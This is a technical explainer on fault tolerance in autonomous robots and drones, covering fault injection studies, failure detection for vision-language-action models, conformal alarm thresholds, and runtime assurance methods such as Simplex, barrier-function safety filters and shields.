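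Rollback works well for pure computation. If an electrical disturbance corrupts the planner's memory, the robot can reload a copy saved a second earlier and calculate the path again. Rollback is less useful against a development fault, because the same program with the same inputs will often fail again.

Rollback is of little use once the robot has acted on the error. If a bad position estimate makes the robot drive off the kerb, reloading its earlier memory leaves it in the road and makes matters worse, because the restored positions of the robot and nearby cars are out of date. The robot has to roll forward instead, which means stopping or steering clear, measuring its position again and planning from there. Neither method can undo an injury if the robot has already knocked someone over.

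After dealing with the error, the system has to stop the fault from causing another error. It can reconfigure itself by isolating the faulty part and using another part to do its job. For example, a robot with a failed encoder can estimate its speed from camera images. If the substitute is worse than the original, the robot enters a degraded mode, in which it drives more slowly or avoids road crossings.

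Reconfiguration is harder when the broken part moves the vehicle. In passive fault-tolerant control, engineers design one controller to cope with certain faults without diagnosing them. In active fault-tolerant control, the system diagnoses the fault and then changes the controller. The passive method avoids the delay of diagnosis but handles only a few faults.

Active control can keep a four-rotor drone level after one rotor stops, but the drone has to give up control of its heading. Normally, the rotors' combined thrust holds the drone up, and differences in thrust between them control roll, pitch and yaw (its heading). Diagonally opposite rotors turn the same way and neighbours turn in opposite directions, so their twisting effects on the body cancel out. If one rotor stops, the rotor diagonally opposite would tip the drone over, so the controller has to reduce its thrust almost to zero.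 The other two then have to carry the whole weight at about twice their normal thrust, which is possible only if they have enough power in reserve. Because both turn the same way, their twisting effects no longer cancel out and the drone spins.

*Quadrotor Three-Motor Emergency Landing*, by a developer who posts as amovlgf, describes an experimental change of this kind to PX4, another open-source flight controller. The software identifies the stopped motor, removes it from the calculation that divides thrust among the motors, and immediately switches to landing. It lets the drone spin and prioritizes keeping it level and slowing its descent. The change is meant to make the landing less violent, and the developer explicitly does not claim that it allows normal flight on three motors.

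If no degraded mode is acceptable, the system has to reach a safe state. For a delivery robot this usually means stopping at the edge of the pavement, but stopping halfway across a road is dangerous. A drone can't just switch off its motors, because it would fall. The safe state depends on where the machine is, and reaching it takes working sensors, motors and software, sometimes including a separate fallback controller.

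### An office robot with 30 known faults

Most of these techniques existed separately long before anyone combined them in one robot. Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre (2015), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, built a complete version for a small wheeled robot that delivered objects in an office. They first identified 30 faults by listing how each software module could fail, what might cause the failure and how serious it would be.

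Timing checks detected 17 of the 30 faults, reasonableness checks detected 9, and a standard check for transmission errors detected one. The other three needed a more elaborate method. Two were wheel motor faults, which the robot diagnosed by comparing several models of its motion, and the third was a loss of accuracy in its position estimate. Simple checks therefore detected most faults, at least among those the designers had thought of.

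Each check produced a yes-or-no residual, and a table matched patterns of residuals to faults. If a pattern matched no known fault, the design called for the robot to stop in a safe state. Otherwise, the response depended on how severe the fault was.

| Severity | Reaction | What happened in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Change a module's settings | The localisation software ran late, so the robot reduced the number of positions it considered |
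| Medium | Do the same task another way | A wide corridor put the walls beyond the sonars' range, so the robot navigated by its wheels |
| Serious, operator reachable | Ask a person for help | The robot got lost, and an operator drove it and corrected its position |
| Serious, operator unreachable | Stop and wait | The Wi-Fi link failed for a few seconds during remote driving |
| Fatal | Abandon the mission | Not tried |

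The trial covered about 75 metres in under five minutes. The motors were real, but the researchers simulated the sonar readings so they could introduce faults when they wanted. The robot reached its destination with human help.

Recovery can replace one error with another. In one episode, an unexpected obstacle forced the robot to take a detour, and its position on the map no longer agreed with its wheel measurements. Either faulty map-based localisation or slipping wheels could explain the mismatch. The designers had decided that slipping was negligible over short distances indoors, so the robot diagnosed a localisation fault and switched to wheel measurements. The diagnosis was probably correct, but the estimated position jumped, and the robot tried to go backwards along its path and ended up lost.

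Later, after a simulated permanent sonar failure, the robot carried on without obstacle avoidance and bumped into something. Crestani and colleagues had rated this failure as medium because the robot could continue its mission without help. Continuing may be tolerable at 0.3 metres per second in an office, but a robot on a public pavement should stop. Its designers would therefore have to rate severity by possible harm as well as by the effect on the mission.

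The trial shows that all the parts can work together, but not how often they would succeed, because the researchers chose the faults themselves and report a single mission in detail.

### Acting before the hazard develops

Even a correct diagnosis is useless if it comes too late. The condition is

*T*(detect) + *T*(decide) + *T*(act) < *T*(hazard)

where *T*(hazard) is the time the hazard takes to develop once the fault is active.

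Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 2 metres per second when its range finder fails, three metres before a litter bin. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs one metre to stop. It covers the other two metres in one second, so it has that long to detect the fault and decide to brake. If wet leaves halve its braking rate, its stopping distance doubles to two metres and it has only half a second.

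Faster detection usually means more false alarms. Suppose a healthy sensor gives a suspicious reading 1% of the time and produces ten readings a second. A robot that reacts to every suspicious reading will brake for no reason about every ten seconds. If it waits for three in a row, and the errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one every 28 hours. Waiting adds 0.2 seconds, which still leaves the robot in the example enough time to avoid the bin. With a two-second wait like ArduPilot's, it would hit the bin before it reacted.

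In 2024, Khan, Ivaki and Madeira showed in *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience* how tight this limit can be for drones. They simulated drones running PX4 and corrupted the readings from the accelerometers, the gyroscopes (which measure rotation), or both. The faults included frozen readings, zeros, noise and extreme values, and lasted 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds. They tested 21 faults at each duration on 10 missions, for a total of 840 faulty flights.

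Faults of only two seconds ruined 80% of the missions, and 73% of these failures were crashes. The other 27% ended with the failsafe taking over. The failsafe needed at least 1.9 seconds to activate, so many drones had probably lost control by then. With 30-second faults, the share of crashes among failed missions fell to 34%, apparently because the failsafe had longer to respond. (The paper's discussion gives an overall failsafe rate of 62.5%, but according to its own table this is the average share of crashes.)

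The test was harsh because each fault affected all the redundant sensors at once. PX4 normally tries a spare sensor before it starts the failsafe, but here the spares were also faulty. The results have little bearing on a drone with one broken sensor, but they are relevant to faults with a shared cause, such as an attack with loud sound, which can disturb every gyroscope on board.

### What coverage is worth

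Coverage is the probability *c* that a system detects and handles an active fault. It matters most in systems with spare parts, because a spare is useless if the system doesn't switch to it.

Suppose a robot has two identical computers, either of which can do the whole job. Each fails with probability *q* during a mission, independently of the other. The robot fails if both computers fail, which has probability *q*². It also fails if one computer fails and the robot doesn't handle it. Either computer can be the one that fails, so this adds about 2*q*(1 − *c*). Altogether,

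P(system failure) ≈ 2*q*(1 − *c*) + *q*²

If *q* is 0.001, a robot with a single computer fails in one mission in 1,000. The table shows what a second computer achieves.

| Coverage | Probability of system failure |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000001 |
| 99.9% | 0.000003 |
| 99% | 0.000021 |
| 90% | 0.000201 |
| 50% | 0.001001 |

Lowering coverage from 100% to 99% makes the robot 21 times more likely to fail. At 50% coverage, adding a second computer does not make the robot more reliable, because twice as many computers can fail and the robot handles only half of the failures.

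According to the formula, at 99% coverage, halving *q* roughly halves the probability of system failure, while raising coverage to 99.9% cuts it to a seventh. But the formula assumes that the computers fail independently. Two computers running the same software can fail together for the same reason, so some designers use diverse versions of the software.

### Injecting faults to measure coverage

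Real faults are too rare to measure coverage from, so engineers inject faults by corrupting sensor data, delaying messages, stopping programs or flipping bits in memory, and count how many the system handles. If it handles every one of about 300 representative faults, they can claim at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence, while claiming 99.9% with the same confidence requires about 3,000 such faults.

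Representative faults are hard to choose. In simulations by Khan and colleagues, drones completed 67.5% of missions when the accelerometers returned zeros, but only 5% when they returned random values. Injecting mostly zeros will therefore make a drone look more fault-tolerant than injecting mostly random values. The mix of injected faults should match the mix that occurs in service, but developers of a new robot rarely know what that is.

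The harm a fault does also depends on where it occurs. In *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues flipped single bits during a simulated drone's calculations and found that flips in perception did less harm than flips in planning and control. Perception contains much overlapping information, so correct neighbouring points in a map of obstacles can outweigh one wrong point, whereas a wrong steering command goes straight to the motors.

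The manoeuvre can affect the outcome as much as the fault does. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on a real onboard computer connected to a simulated road, and dropped camera frames. When the loss rose from 1% to 10% of frames, the success rate for following another vehicle fell only from 99.6% to 94.2%. For overtaking, it fell from 97.1% to 54.6%, so a campaign that tested only following would have missed most of the danger.

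Preparing such tests by hand is slow, so Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write them, which they estimate makes preparation 72 times faster. The generated tests reproduced the general trend, but gave an overtaking success rate of 62.3% instead of 54.6% when the cameras lost 10% of frames. They are useful for finding weak points, but engineers would need to check any coverage figure from them against the hand-built tests.

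In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran a larger campaign that injected errors after perception, whatever their original cause. They simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had right of way, and switched injection on in 9,661 of 18,356 simulations. Overall, injection multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 and reduced the average smallest gap between vehicles from 8.62 to 7.02 metres.

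| Injected error | Odds of collision compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle goes undetected | 5.20 times |
| Part of the view is blind | 4.92 times |
| Positions are rotated by a fixed angle | 2.52 times |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 times |
| Information arrives about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.81 times |
| Distances are wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

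These figures probably understate the danger of an active error. In about half of the injection runs, a single random draw at the start determined whether the program would introduce a lasting error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, about four out of five of these runs continued normally with no injected error but still counted as injection runs.

The campaign also did not measure coverage, because the simulated car had a simple controller and no recovery mechanism to test. It does show which perception errors most need a recovery mechanism. Missing a vehicle ranks first, and this error is also hard for the car to detect, because an empty road is a plausible reading. The ranking comes from one junction, and on a motorway a phantom vehicle that causes sudden braking might be more dangerous.

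### Faults in the recovery code

Recovery code rarely runs in normal use, so ordinary testing covers it less than the rest of the software. Fault injection deliberately triggers this code. *Avis* (2021), a tool that injects sensor failures at different stages of a flight, exposed 10 previously unknown bugs in how ArduPilot and PX4 handled failures of inertial sensors and satellite positioning.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that occur when a drone changes mode. The researchers tested Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system their group had developed over eight years. In 11,160 simulated flights, they sent commands, such as an order to land or a pilot's attempt to take over, at awkward times, sometimes combined with wind, poor satellite positioning or a breach of the permitted flying area.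 Seventy-seven flights failed, and the researchers traced these to 11 distinct problems, of which eight were real faults and three were mistakes in the test oracle.

Several of the real faults affected functions that people would rely on in an emergency. One hovering drone ignored an order to land. Another had left its permitted area and was returning automatically, and the pilot could not take over until it had landed. During take-off, the drone ignored every attempt by the pilot to take over in the first second, 65% of attempts between one and five seconds, and none after that. A tester who always waited more than five seconds before taking over would have missed this fault.

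In another case, the drone returned to automatic flight with an old target position still in its memory and flew jerkily. The target was correct when the software saved it, but the drone had moved since, which is the same problem that rollback has on a moving robot.

The developers had tested the software thoroughly by normal standards, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. Over 18 months they found only one of the eight faults. The comparison is fairly strong because Chambers and colleagues tested a frozen copy of the software and the developers did not see the results during that time. But it covers only one system, and nobody knows how many faults both groups missed.

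ArduPilot and PX4 have many more users, but their emergency functions have faults too. *RouthSearch* (2025) describes one in ArduPilot's brake mode, which should stop a drone as quickly as possible. The software sets the target speed to zero but has no response if the drone fails to reach it, so a drone with badly chosen control settings circled endlessly. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) reports 105 previously unknown logic flaws in the two programs, which an AI agent proposed and people confirmed. In eight of them, the software did not properly apply safeguards such as limits on where the drone may fly.

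Adding recovery code can create conflicts between mechanisms that work well separately. Chambers and colleagues give the example of a drone whose mission software reacts after 20 seconds without a signal, while the flight controller below it reacts after 60. The longer wait gives the mission software time to solve the problem first. But if the mission software is still carrying out its solution after 60 seconds, the flight controller may start a different one. According to *A skill fault model for autonomous systems*, no general technique guarantees that the detection and reaction mechanisms in different layers are consistent, so engineers have to test them together.

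## How does a system cope with situations nobody specified?

Crestani and colleagues listed 30 faults beforehand, so they could give their office robot a response to each. Nobody can write such a list for a street, where the delivery robots in the earlier example met a new kind of situation about once every 200 encounters. Most methods for handling such situations aim at robustness rather than fault tolerance.

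Researchers at LAAS divide these methods into systematic and specific treatment. In systematic treatment, the robot keeps choosing its actions based on what it observes, whether or not anything unusual is happening. In specific treatment, it detects a particular adverse situation and starts a contingency procedure written for that situation.

A sofa on the pavement needs only systematic treatment. A planner that recalculates the robot's path several times a second will steer around it, even if the designers never considered sofas, because the planner uses only data on which parts of the pavement are occupied. Fog is a better case for specific treatment, which the designers have to plan in advance. When a monitor detects that the camera's visibility has dropped to ten metres, the robot slows down and returns to its depot.

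Systematic treatment fails when the robot's representation of the world can't describe the situation. Wet concrete is flat and has nothing standing on it, so a planner whose map marks space only as "free" or "occupied" will class it as free and drive the robot into it. A contingency procedure would prevent this only if a designer had thought of wet concrete.

### Sensing and estimating

A robot that has to work out its own response to a situation needs good observations. Lussier and colleagues give the example of detecting obstacles with a camera, a laser and a bumper, which have different weaknesses. Laser light can pass through a glass door and a camera may see only a reflection, but the bumper detects the door on contact. This combination can deal with obstacles that nobody specified, as long as at least one sensor responds in time, which a bumper can't do at high speed.

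Measurements are also noisy, so robots combine them statistically. Suppose the delivery robot's wheels suggest that it is 10.0 metres along the pavement, with a typical error of 0.4 metres, and its laser suggests 10.5 metres, with a typical error of 0.2. A Kalman filter weights the laser's correction by

*K* = 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.8

The new estimate is 10.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 10.4 metres. Its typical error is √(0.2 × 0.4²), or about 0.18 metres, which is smaller than either source's. The designers don't have to list leaves, gravel and ice separately, because all appear as errors in the wheel measurement.

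The filter's estimate is reliable only if errors are roughly the expected size. If the laser software matches the wrong one of two identical fence posts and reports 13 metres, the same formula gives 12.4 metres, still with a stated accuracy of 0.18 metres. Engineers therefore compare the two sources before combining them. The sources should typically differ by about 0.45 metres, so a gap of 3 metres is a reason to reject the laser reading.

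### Changing the plan

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a bridge, deliver two parcels and return, but finds the bridge closed. It can respond at several levels, which Lussier and colleagues describe for autonomous systems in general.

The response that takes the least work is to do the same task another way, for instance by using a different crossing. The executive layer picks an alternative and reports that the plan has failed only when none are left. The planner then tries to repair the plan by removing the actions that are now impossible and building a new plan from the rest, perhaps keeping both deliveries but reversing their order. If repair fails, the robot stops carrying out the old plan, moves to a safe state if necessary and replans from its current situation and remaining goals.

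A planner can make changes to its plan less likely by committing to as little as possible. If the order of the parcels doesn't matter, the plan can leave it open, and a blocked street may then not require a change.

These methods don't need a list of reasons why a bridge might be closed. But the robot must notice that it is not getting across, and its planner must have a correct model of the alternatives. If the robot does not remember the closure, it may keep going back to the same bridge because the shortest route crosses it.

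### Training on varied conditions

A neural network's response to a new situation depends on its training. Developers can make training more varied by randomly changing the light, the friction of the ground or the appearance of objects in a simulator. In adversarial training, a program searches for the most harmful change instead of picking one at random. The developers want weights *θ* that solve

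min over *θ* of the average over *x* of [max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*)]

Here *x* is a training input, *δ* is a change to it, Δ is the set of permitted changes and *L* measures how wrong the network's output is. In each round, the program looks for the permitted change that makes *L* largest, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce *L* for that changed input.

Someone still has to choose which variations Δ contains. If it includes changes in brightness, the network may learn to cope with a dazzling sunset, but the training gives no assurance that it will cope with a carnival float. More variation can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

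Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, have had the broadest training so far. These neural networks turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", into a robot's movements. They can attempt tasks they weren't trained on. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a failure detector of the same name, reports that evaluations had found success rates of 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on unfamiliar ones. Newer models may do better, but a robot that fails even one task in ten needs a way to detect its failures.

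### Recognising the unfamiliar

One approach is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. Engineers take the network's internal features for the input, a list of numbers *f*, and compare them with the mean *μ* and covariance Σ of the same features over the training data. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

Unlike ordinary distance, the Mahalanobis distance *d* accounts for how features vary together. Suppose two features both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. But *d*² is about 4 for (2, 2) and 80 for (2, −2), because the two features almost never differ by that much in training.

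*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this distance to two VLAs and combines it with a check for inconsistent plans. A VLA often plans a batch of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. In the *FailureSpot* (2026) experiments, for example, the model π₀ plans 50 movements and executes five, so most of each batch overlaps with the next. If successive batches keep differing on where the robot's hand should go, the robot is probably failing. The combined detector raises an alarm when either the distance or the inconsistency is too high. It needs no examples of failure and adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

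Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real manipulation tasks, with roughly 80 runs per policy. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that catches every failure without a false alarm. Across the six tasks and two VLAs, their results average 0.86 for the combined detector and 0.82 for the best of three slower baselines. The indecision check scores higher on its own, at 0.89, and the distance alone scores 0.82. The distance often gives an earlier warning, but unfamiliarity seems to be a weaker sign of failure than indecision.

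A robot can succeed in unfamiliar surroundings and fail in familiar ones. A delivery robot that stopped for every new shopfront, for example, would not finish its round. *VLA-Scope* (2026) therefore combines unfamiliarity with features of the robot's movements to predict whether the run will fail.

*SAFE* learns from failures directly, by training a small network on both successful and failed runs to produce a failure score from the VLA's internal features. In simulation, the best version gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 74% for the best baseline and 50% for guessing. A real-world trial of the detector covered 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. In two of the failures the paper illustrates, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip.

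### Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score is useful only with a threshold. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from past runs, without assuming a particular distribution of scores.

Engineers record the highest failure score in each of 99 successful runs and set the alarm threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, the 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

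In general, with *n* calibration runs and a false-alarm limit *α*, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. A limit of 0.1% takes at least 999 successful runs. The limit also applies per run, so a robot that makes 40 deliveries a day with a 5% limit could still have about two false alarms a day. *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* use a version in which the threshold changes during the run, because normal scores may rise and fall as a task progresses.

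The guarantee covers only false alarms. If a broken detector produced random numbers, its threshold would still keep false alarms within the 5% limit, but the detector would catch only about 5% of failures.

Even the false-alarm limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 runs, about 44% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 5%. This probably partly explains why, in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary conformal thresholds met the limit on familiar tasks in only 57–71% of 14 cases. The cases covered ten ways of dividing the simulated tasks into familiar and unfamiliar ones, and the limits tested ranged from 10% to 50%.

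On unfamiliar tasks, they met it in at most 21%. The calculation no longer applies to these tasks, because the new runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. The delivery robot would have the same problem if engineers calibrated it in summer, and snow later raised all its failure scores.

Podolinsky and colleagues use a stricter method that limits false alarms and missed failures together, with 90% confidence. It needs examples of both failed and successful runs, and it returns no threshold if the data can't support both limits. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 cases, depending on the limit. In the others, both limits held on every set of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of cases and the limit on missed failures in 57–90%. The method is a clear improvement but not a guarantee. Even a 10% false-alarm limit would be too loose for most robots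 on a street.

Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on how often the robot fails. If a fraction *π* of runs fail, and the detector catches a fraction *β* of failures and gives false alarms in a fraction *α* of successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

P(failure | alarm) = *πβ*/(*πβ* + (1 − *π*)*α*)

As a robot improves, a growing share of its failure detector's alarms will be false, and its operators may start to ignore them. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful runs. If 40% of runs fail, as they might for a VLA on an unfamiliar task, 91% of alarms are real. If 1% of runs fail, only 14% of alarms are real.

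### Warnings that come in time

Many studies count a failure as detected even if the alarm comes afterwards, for example once a robot has already dropped a plate. Podolinsky and colleagues count only alarms at or before the moment when the mistake becomes obvious. The language model Gemini marked that moment in each video, so the timings may contain errors. The researchers also train their detector only on the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it learns what leads up to a failure.

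The table gives the percentage of failures each detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random would score about 20% at best.

| What was new in the unfamiliar tasks | New detector, familiar tasks | *SAFE*, familiar tasks | New detector, unfamiliar tasks | *SAFE*, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task (simulated) | 67.9 | 64.6 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
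| The combination of skill, objects and layout (simulated) | 67.0 | 64.7 | 47.0 | 41.2 |
| The whole skill, such as pushing buttons (simulated) | 67.8 | 62.5 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| The task (real robot) | 47.6 | 44.5 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

The *SAFE* column shows results for one of its two versions. The new detector has its largest lead when the whole skill is new, which supports the idea of training on the lead-up to a failure. But on a real robot with an unfamiliar task, both detectors do only slightly better than chance. That result is uncertain because the real-robot test had eight tasks, with one held out at a time.

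Results look much better when the monitor has seen the task before. In *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model monitored camera images of a two-armed robot packing reels into a container. In 40 real trials there were 18 failures, of the kind that missed grasps or drops might cause. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13. The monitor never triggered a recovery by mistake, but with only 40 trials, the true rate of false triggers could still be about 7% per trial. Each prediction took 180 to 200 milliseconds, so a recovery begins at least that long after a failure.

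Ajith and colleagues compared their monitor with others only on recorded runs. With 100 labelled examples, the monitor reached an average precision of 72% for failures, against 68% and 61% for two other models trained on the same labels. With 52 examples, it reached only 46%, while one of the other models reached 59%. Even a monitor that starts from a large pre-trained model seems to need a fair number of labelled runs to recognise failures well.

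### Choosing a response

After detecting an anomaly, a robot still needs a way to recover. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a simple recovery sequence that doesn't require a diagnosis. The robot first pauses for a few seconds. If the anomaly persists, it moves slightly, and if that doesn't help, it returns to a starting position from which it has succeeded before and tries again. The small movement can also clear a false alarm because it slightly changes the camera's angle. The sequence suits a robot arm at a table better than a vehicle in traffic, which may not be able to pause or start again.

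A robot can also run tests to find out what has gone wrong. In *Self-Debugging Robots*, Thierauf and Scheutz covered the head camera of a wheeled robot that had an arm, so the robot seemed to see obstacles everywhere and could not move on. The robot held its gripper in front of the camera and failed to see it, so either the camera or the arm was at fault. It then moved the gripper in front of its laser, which detected it, so the arm was working. The robot swept its arm across the camera, cleared the obstruction and continued. The program picks tests that would rule out about half of the remaining explanations, whatever the result.

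Nobody had scripted this sequence of tests, but Thierauf and Scheutz assume that the robot already has a list of the possible failure states and the actions that resolve them. The list included "camera obstructed" and the sweeping movement. When the researchers triggered the emergency stop, which cut power to the motors, the robot could only call for help.

Language models might supply responses that nobody specified in advance. *ConditionNET* (2025) mentions an earlier system, REFLECT, that prompts a language model to plan a recovery, given a description of the scene and the reason for the anomaly. In *FrankenBot* (2025), fixed rules check for predefined anomalies, a small language model handles those that are easy to recover from, and harder ones go to slower, more careful replanning.

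A recovery plan may sound sensible but be impossible to carry out or make things worse. *ConditionNET* partly guards against this by learning what must be true before each action can work, so it can limit a recovery to actions that are currently feasible, but a feasible action can still be dangerous. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) starts from general fallback strategies, such as landing a drone on an empty flat roof or parking a car on a vacant road shoulder. The robot must then find a place that fits the description and a path that avoids hazards, including those unrelated to the original alarm. Finding such places in advance helps because a drone that has lost its route may not have time to search for a suitable roof.

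### Does generalisation make lists unnecessary?

If a robot's training is broad enough, its designers might not need to list situations at all. Some evidence supports this. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeeded at 30–60% of unfamiliar tasks, while a controller that follows a fixed script succeeds at none outside its script. Failures also seem to have something in common across tasks. In one of the models that *SAFE* examines, failed runs of different tasks ended up in the same region of the network's internal features, which is why a failure detector trained on some tasks can work on others.

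The argument's weakness is that unfamiliar tasks, on which VLAs fail more often, also tend to make the detectors less accurate and invalidate their thresholds. The most worrying errors are confident ones. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a robot that stops or ignores its instructions, because its features look normal and its movements are consistent. They conclude that nobody should rely on such a detector alone for safety around people. A delivery robot that mistakes wet concrete for pavement would probably also drive into it without hesitating.

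Even with broad training, developers still have to list the conditions to vary in training, the runs to calibrate on and the recoveries the robot may use. These lists can be much shorter than a list of everything on a street, which is probably the best argument for generalisation. For example, a robot that can stop safely doesn't need to identify the obstacle ahead.

But the robot does need to be able to stop safely. It can't do that halfway across a road, and carrying on would mean relying on the planner that has just triggered the alarm. The designers have to make sure beforehand that the robot has a safe response available wherever the alarm might sound. For instance, they could let it start crossing only if it could finish or turn back without that planner.

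## Can a verified fallback protect an unverified controller?

A delivery robot with an unreliable planner could still cross a road safely if a simpler, proven program could always take over and get it to a kerb. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a monitor checks an unverified controller and overrides it, or hands control to a verified fallback controller, before the system becomes unsafe. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the fallback, which can be small, so the main controller can be a neural network too large for any verifier.

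### From rejecting commands to taking over

An early version is the safety bag, a separate program that checks each command against stated rules and rejects any that break them. In Austria's Elektra railway interlocking system, which entered service in 1989, one channel works out commands for points and signals, and a second channel, the safety bag, checks them against rules such as never setting two conflicting routes at once. The second channel only needs to recognise a dangerous route, which is much simpler than finding the best one for a train.

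Rejecting a command is enough on a railway because the signals stay red and the trains wait. A car travelling at 15 metres per second keeps moving when its monitor rejects a steering command, so another controller has to steer.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has a main controller that performs well but comes with no guarantee, a simple fallback controller that engineers can analyse, and a monitor that switches between them. Its original purpose was to let engineers try out new control software on a running system. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the example of the Boeing 777, which used control laws from the older 747 to back up its new flight control software.

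### When the monitor has to switch

A state is recoverable if the fallback can take over in that state and keep the system safe from then on. The monitor may leave the main controller in charge until the next check only if, whatever the main controller commands, every state the system could reach by then is recoverable.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, this condition keeps it safe. Each successful check ensures that the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, so if that next check fails, the fallback can take over. This holds regardless of how good the main controller is.

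Suppose a car approaches a fixed obstacle at 15 metres per second. The fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The table shows how far the car travels, in metres.

| Part of the stop | Fallback takes over now | Main controller may first accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s | Fallback takes over now, on wet ground |
|---|---|---|---|
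| Before the next check | 0 | 1.51 | 0 |
| During the delay | 4.50 | 4.56 | 4.50 |
| While braking | 18.75 | 19.25 | 37.50 |
| Total | 23.25 | 25.32 | 42.00 |

A monitor that used only the first total would allow another 0.1 seconds of driving at 23.5 metres from the obstacle. By the next check, the car could be 21.99 metres away, travelling at 15.2 metres per second, and need 23.81 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback at about 25.3 metres.

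If wet ground halves the braking rate, the car needs 42 metres to stop even if the fallback takes over immediately. A monitor set for dry ground still switches to the fallback at 25.3 metres, and although both work as designed, the car hits the obstacle at about 10 metres per second. The monitor gets no advance warning because it compares the distance to the obstacle with one calculated for dry ground. Engineers could assume wet ground at all times, but then the monitor would have to intervene at 44.6 metres even on dry days.

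### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the main controller completely, even if its command was only slightly too fast. A safety filter adjusts the command instead. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which is zero or positive when the state *x* is safe and negative when it is not. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. Well inside the safe region, *h* is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, *h* is zero and may not fall at all, so the system can't leave the region. The filter picks the permitted command *u* that is closest to the one the main controller wanted:

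minimise |*u* − *u*(wanted)|² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a litter bin. If *d* is its distance from the bin, then *h* = *d* − 0.5. Driving towards the bin at speed *v* reduces *h* at that rate, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *αh*. With *α* = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away and up to 1 metre per second when it is 1.5 metres away. At 1.5 metres, the filter would therefore reduce a commanded speed of 2 metres per second to 1, but leave a commanded speed of 0.8 unchanged.

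This barrier function does not account for the robot's limited brakes. Following the limit down from 2 metres per second requires a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which the robot can just manage on dry pavement but not on wet leaves. A better barrier would include the stopping distance. For more complicated machines, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, call constructing a valid barrier function an open problem.

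### Shields and synthesised rules

A shield filters the choices of a learned policy, usually one that picks from a short list of actions such as "wait" and "go". Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. Engineers write a finite model of the robot and its surroundings, and a program works backwards from disaster:

1. Mark every state in which the robot and a car collide.
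2. Mark every state in which each action open to the robot could lead to a marked state, depending on what the traffic does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. Suppose the robot needs three steps to clear a road, can't reverse, and sees a car that could arrive in two steps. After its first step, the robot would not yet have collided, but it couldn't get out of the road in time by stopping or continuing. The program has marked that state, so the shield blocks the first step. The shield can also work during training, so the robot can learn to avoid cars without hitting them.

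As in model checking, the guarantee doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as cyclists.

SMOF, a safety monitoring framework from the LAAS laboratory, uses a model checker to find a monitor's rules. Engineers start with a hazard analysis and turn each hazard into a condition the monitor can observe. For example, Törngren and colleagues quote the condition that a robot must not exceed a certain speed while its arm is unfolded. If speed can be low, close to the limit or above it, and the arm can be folded or unfolded, there are six states. The state with speed above the limit and the arm unfolded is catastrophic. Three others are warning states, from which the robot could enter the catastrophic state in one step.

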